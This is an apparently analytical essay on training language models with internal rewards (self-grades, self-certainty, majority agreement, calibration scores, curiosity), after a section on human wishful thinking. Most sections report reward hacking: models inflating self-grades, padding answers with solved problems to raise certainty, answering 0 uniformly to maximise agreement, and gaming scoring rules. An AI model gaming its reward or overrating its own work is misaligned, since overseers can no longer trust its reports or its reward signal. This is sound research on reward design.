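Anticipation can be easier to study than self-image, because an experimenter can give people something unpleasant to anticipate. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify visual patterns and paid them for correct answers. Some patterns meant that the person might receive an electric shock. Their answers did not affect the chance of a shock, so people who mistook a threatening pattern for a safe one lost money, and perhaps felt calmer while they waited.

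People were less accurate when the correct answer was the pattern linked to a shock. The bias was stronger when the patterns were harder to tell apart, and also appeared when the threat was losing money. Since the experimenters controlled which pattern was threatening, a shared cause such as a naturally cheerful temperament can't explain the result. This is some of the most direct evidence that people's beliefs respond to how unpleasant it would be to hold them.

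The evidence gives less support to Brunnermeier and Parker's model of convenient beliefs. Under the model, a larger reward for accuracy should reduce the bias, but in the experiments it did so only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer. The bias also disappeared when the patterns were linked to monetary gains, although the model allows people to enjoy anticipating a gain as well as to escape dread. The results therefore support a term for dread, but not a formula that treats hopeful and fearful anticipation alike.

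## Training AI systems on their own confidence, surprise or self-grades

An experimenter has to infer a person's reward from their choices, but the designer of an AI system writes the reward, so anyone can see how it depends on the system's predictions and then observe what training does. Most recent work of this kind uses language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one of them. A designer can calculate a reward from those probabilities, or from a grade or confidence level that the model writes down, which is attractive because nobody has to supply the right answers.

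### Reinforcement without a plan

The earlier analysis was about what an agent would choose if it understood its reward, but training doesn't require that understanding. In reinforcement learning, a training program has the model write several responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make responses with above-average scores more likely.

Suppose a model grades its own work and the grade is the reward. At first it writes a grade of 1 in a fifth of its responses and 0.5 in the rest, for an average of 0.6. Training makes the responses graded 1 more common, because their reward is 0.4 above average, and the others rarer, because theirs is 0.1 below. After enough rounds nearly every grade is 1, although the model may never have represented the connection between grades and rewards.

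An agent that plans could exploit a reward in a way it had never tried, whereas this kind of training can only reinforce behaviour that has already appeared. But some safeguards for planners, such as having the agent judge possible futures by its present beliefs, don't stop self-grades from rising here, because the training program updates the model without using the model's judgement. Rising self-grades therefore show which behaviour the reward reinforces, and are not by themselves evidence that the model meant to cheat.

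### Grades the model gives itself

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests this case directly. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement that produces a reward instead of doing the task. In the paper's formal model, the agent chooses a response *y* and a grade *g* between 0 and 1, and its reward is *g*. If honest work earns at most *r* on average, with *r* below 1, then writing a grade of 1 gains at least 1 − *r* at that step and loses no later reward. The best policy is therefore always to write 1, whatever the quality of *y*.

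They trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. An automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary served as accuracy on the last task. There were three versions of the training:

- The model wrote no grade, and its reward was its accuracy.
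- The model graded itself, but its reward was still its accuracy.
- The model graded itself, and the grade was its reward.

The last two versions used the same prompts, so any difference in their grades should come from whether the grades set the reward. When they did, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 without self-grading.

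Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the model's average self-grade minus its average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and about 0.55 when they didn't. Basing the reward on the grades therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation, and the model greatly overrated its summaries even without that incentive. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grades set the reward and near zero or negative when they didn't.

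Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do the arithmetic. The reward had no term for accuracy, so a correct answer raised it only if the model tended to grade correct answers higher, and that advantage disappears once every grade is 1. Africa and Ting tested two fairly small models and don't report how many times they repeated each run, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

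### Rewarding certainty

A designer can also skip the written grade and reward the certainty in the model's token probabilities. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, did this with a method called Intuitor. Its only reward is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from treating all tokens as equally likely. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the self-certainty at one step is

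−(1/*V*) × the sum over all tokens *j* of ln(*V* × *p*ⱼ),

and the reward is its average over the response.

With a vocabulary of two tokens, equal probabilities give a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. The value has no upper limit, and swapping the two probabilities doesn't change it. The formula rewards confidence regardless of what the model is confident about. It fails the earlier check of holding the evidence fixed and changing the belief.

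Even so, it worked surprisingly well at first. Zhao and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 math problems. The table gives its accuracy on two math tests and one programming test.

| Training reward | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 (competition maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Right answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
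| Own certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Rewarding certainty can help because models tend to be surer of correct answers. But some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted the same model's MATH500 answers by whether they were correct and whether they followed the required format.

| Training step | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | All right answers |
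|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

In the first 20 steps, the model learned to present its answers properly but didn't find more of them. After that it got worse. (Zhang and colleagues give the last total as 235, but that is the sum of their two categories of wrong answers.) Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in an argument, also became rarer during training. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model began underconfident, overanalysing problems and failing to finish, and became overconfident, settling on its first idea.

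### How the gains turn into collapse

In longer runs, accuracy can fall to zero. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, the model's self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. On one problem that required the divisors of 284, an early version of the model listed them correctly. The final version left out 142 and got the wrong answer, but with higher self-certainty.

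Lu and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show how the same reward can first help and then harm. In it, an AI system can give three responses to a question. The most common response is wrong and has a certainty of 0, the right one has a certainty of 1, and a rare wrong one has a certainty of 2. Training multiplies each response's weight by a factor once for every unit of certainty, and this factor grows as training goes on.

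| Factor | Wrong, certainty 0 | Right, certainty 1 | Wrong, certainty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 9 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 50 | 2% | 27% | 71% |

At first, training mostly replaces hesitant mistakes with right answers, but later it replaces right answers with confident mistakes. The reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, so a designer who watched only the reward would miss the decline. The example proves that this can happen, but not that every language model behaves this way.

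*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that performance rose and then fell under every internal reward it tested. The early gains depended on how well the model's confidence matched correctness before training. In programming tasks, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that certainty rewards shortened responses from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer and made them more repetitive. With outside checks on the code, responses stayed at about 5,300 tokens. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models whose mathematics training had collapsed under a certainty reward also did worse on programming and general knowledge.

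Zhao and colleagues report stable training and argue that it depends on which model calculates the certainty. When a frozen copy of the original model did so, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. The easy text raised its average certainty, and its accuracy collapsed near step 100. This didn't happen when the model's own current probabilities set the reward. They also found that training collapsed if the program adjusted the probabilities directly to raise certainty, instead of reinforcing the responses with higher certainty than others to the same question.

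But the collapse that Lu and colleagues observed also occurred with scores from the current model, so updating the scorer does not reliably prevent it. Zhang and colleagues even saw a decline with the same three-billion-parameter model and problems that Zhao and colleagues had used. The settings seem to matter a great deal. For larger models, Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the instructions, lower the learning rate and sample more responses, because their original settings caused a collapse at the start.

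Weakening or simplifying the reward does not prevent the collapse. Lu and colleagues tried ignoring a random 40% of responses, which slowed the collapse but left accuracy at 15% by the end of training. When they gave a reward of 1 to the two most certain responses out of eight and 0 to the others, accuracy ended at 6%.

### Rewarding agreement with itself

Another internal reward uses a vote among the model's own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model answers each question several times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. Responses that give that answer earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.

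Suppose a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer on each of 100 questions. It is right 60% of the time on 70 of them and 40% of the time on the other 30, so its average accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each question, it gets the 70 right and the 30 wrong, and its accuracy rises to 70%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that this reward drives the probability of the most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right.

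A model rewarded for agreement among its responses can earn the full reward more easily by ignoring the questions than by answering them. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its responses agreed, so it earned the maximum reward.

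### Checking confidence against an answer

Ordinary training on right answers can also make a model overconfident. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is the same whether the model was sure or guessing, so it gives the model no reason to report doubt. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) adds that, without a term to preserve variety, the best policy under this reward puts all its probability on a single correct response, and that such policies tend to stay overconfident when the question changes slightly.

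Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a scoring rule. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and its reward is

correctness − (*q* − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. This is the rule used earlier to score an agent's belief about its ability. For any answer, the best confidence is therefore its chance *p* of being right, which gives an expected reward of *p*², so among answers with honest confidence, the best is the one most likely to be right.

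The table compares this reward with others for a model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right. In the last column, the model gives a wrong answer and correctly reports that it is wrong.

| Reward | Best answer, confidence 0.6 | Best answer, confidence 1 | Wrong on purpose, confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Correctness alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Brier score alone | −0.24 | −0.4 | 0 |
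| Correctness plus Brier score | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.07 | minus infinity | 0 |

If the reward is only the model's confidence, claiming certainty always maximizes it. Once the reward compares confidence with an outside answer, claiming certainty lowers the expected reward from 0.36 to 0.2. The Brier score alone has a different flaw, because a model can score well by deliberately answering wrongly and predicting that it is wrong. This is the earlier problem of an agent that makes its predictions come true. The correctness term solves it by rewarding a right answer more than an accurate prediction of a wrong one.

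The reward for correctness has to be large enough relative to the scoring rule's penalty. If correctness had a weight of only 0.5, a model with less than a 50% chance of being right would earn more reward by answering wrongly on purpose. With the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit, the same problem arises at a weight of 1 whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues therefore require a scoring rule with bounded penalties.

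The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its success rate, measured over groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
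|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The scoring rule nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and barely changed accuracy. Only a little of the drop in error came from asking the model to discuss its uncertainty. The same instructions lowered the error of the model trained on correctness alone only from 0.37 to 0.34.

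*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that the two goals can push a model's parameters in different directions during training, even if the ideal model would satisfy both. The 0.9-percentage-point loss on HotpotQA is consistent with such a conflict but suggests it was small there. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the combined reward and also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning.

On the other tests, the calibration error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Training compared its confidence with the facts only on HotpotQA, so its calibration elsewhere depends on how well that training transfers.

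### Curiosity and the pull of noise

Designers have also rewarded systems for being wrong. An agent that explores a maze or a video game may go a long time without finding anything useful, so the designer adds a curiosity reward equal to its prediction error:

(what the agent observed − what it predicted)².

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described agents with a reward that depended on their own predictions. Such an agent goes where its predictions fail, learns to predict what happens there, and moves on as the reward fades.

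Some things never become predictable. As with the Brier score, learning can remove the bias from the error but not the variance. If a screen in a maze shows 0 or 1 at random, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25 every time. Once an agent rewarded for prediction error has learned the rest of the maze, only the screen still rewards it. The agent may then settle in front of the screen, just as an agent that minimises surprise may settle in a dark room. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel, which brought up a random picture. The agent then took much longer to learn to reach the goal.

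The usual remedies try to reward only the part of the error that learning can remove:

| Reward | Unfamiliar but predictable room | The same room once learned | Random screen once learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | High | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fall in error since an earlier version of the model | High while it learns | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement among several separate models | High | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction error minus the expected noise | High | 0 | 0 |

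Schmidhuber proposed the first remedy, rewarding progress, also in 1991. It compares two error estimates, either of which can be misleading by chance. Rewarding disagreement between models avoids that comparison, since the models all eventually predict 0.5 for the screen, but it gives no reward for exploring anything they all get wrong in the same way. Subtracting expected noise requires the agent to judge which errors are unavoidable. If it mistakes a difficult pattern for noise, it will stop investigating too early.

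Another method, random network distillation, rewards the agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed program applied to what it currently sees. The same picture always produces the same output, so a repeated picture soon stops giving a reward. An endless supply of new random pictures can still keep the agent watching.

### What the outside anchor has to do

The calibration reward works better than the others because it scores the model's confidence against an outside answer and falls as the two move apart. Calculating the reward outside the trained system is not enough on its own, and neither is rewarding right answers. The frozen copy in the Intuitor experiment was outside the model, but the model still exploited it because the copy measured how predictable the text was and had no information about the right answer. Training on correctness alone did not score confidence, and calibration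 on unfamiliar tests got worse. Curiosity rewards compare each prediction with a fact, but the reward rises when the two differ, and the agent can choose which facts it encounters.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) provides more direct evidence that wrong self-assessments cause the collapse. When a model was trained on its own majority vote, each round reinforced earlier mistakes, and the share of correct votes fell steadily before performance collapsed. Training became stable when the researchers used the true answers to remove the mistaken votes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise concludes that agreement among a model's own answers does not independently guarantee that they are correct, though refinements can reduce the risk.

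Some refinements do well without correct answers to train on. Lu and colleagues rank the tokens in each response by certainty and compare responses at ten points in the ranking. One response beats another if it is more certain at eight or more points, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. Responses under 550 tokens don't count, which also rules out the very short templates that a certainty reward can produce. After 115 training steps, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.3% on 12 tests, compared with 39.2% before training and 43.8% after training on correct answers. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines certainty with agreement among answers, so a response must do well on both.

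These results are evidence against the claim that every purely internal reward soon collapses. But 115 steps is a short run, and even a more careful comparison of certainties can't identify a mistake that the model makes consistently and confidently. Less direct anchors may also help. With a penalty for moving too far from the original model, Intuitor scored 15.3% on programming, compared with 8.1% without it. However, the penalty only limits the drift and doesn't identify which changes are mistakes.

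A designer with few right answers can still use them to decide when to stop training. Lu and colleagues chose the best version of Intuitor by testing it on problems with known answers, and they needed that test to know that step 30 was better than step 80. A designer can also use certainty only at the start. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on certainty for one pass through the problems and on right answers for a second pass. It scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with right answers. Averaging the two signals in a single pass did slightly worse than right answers alone, so the order of the signals may matter as much as their weights.
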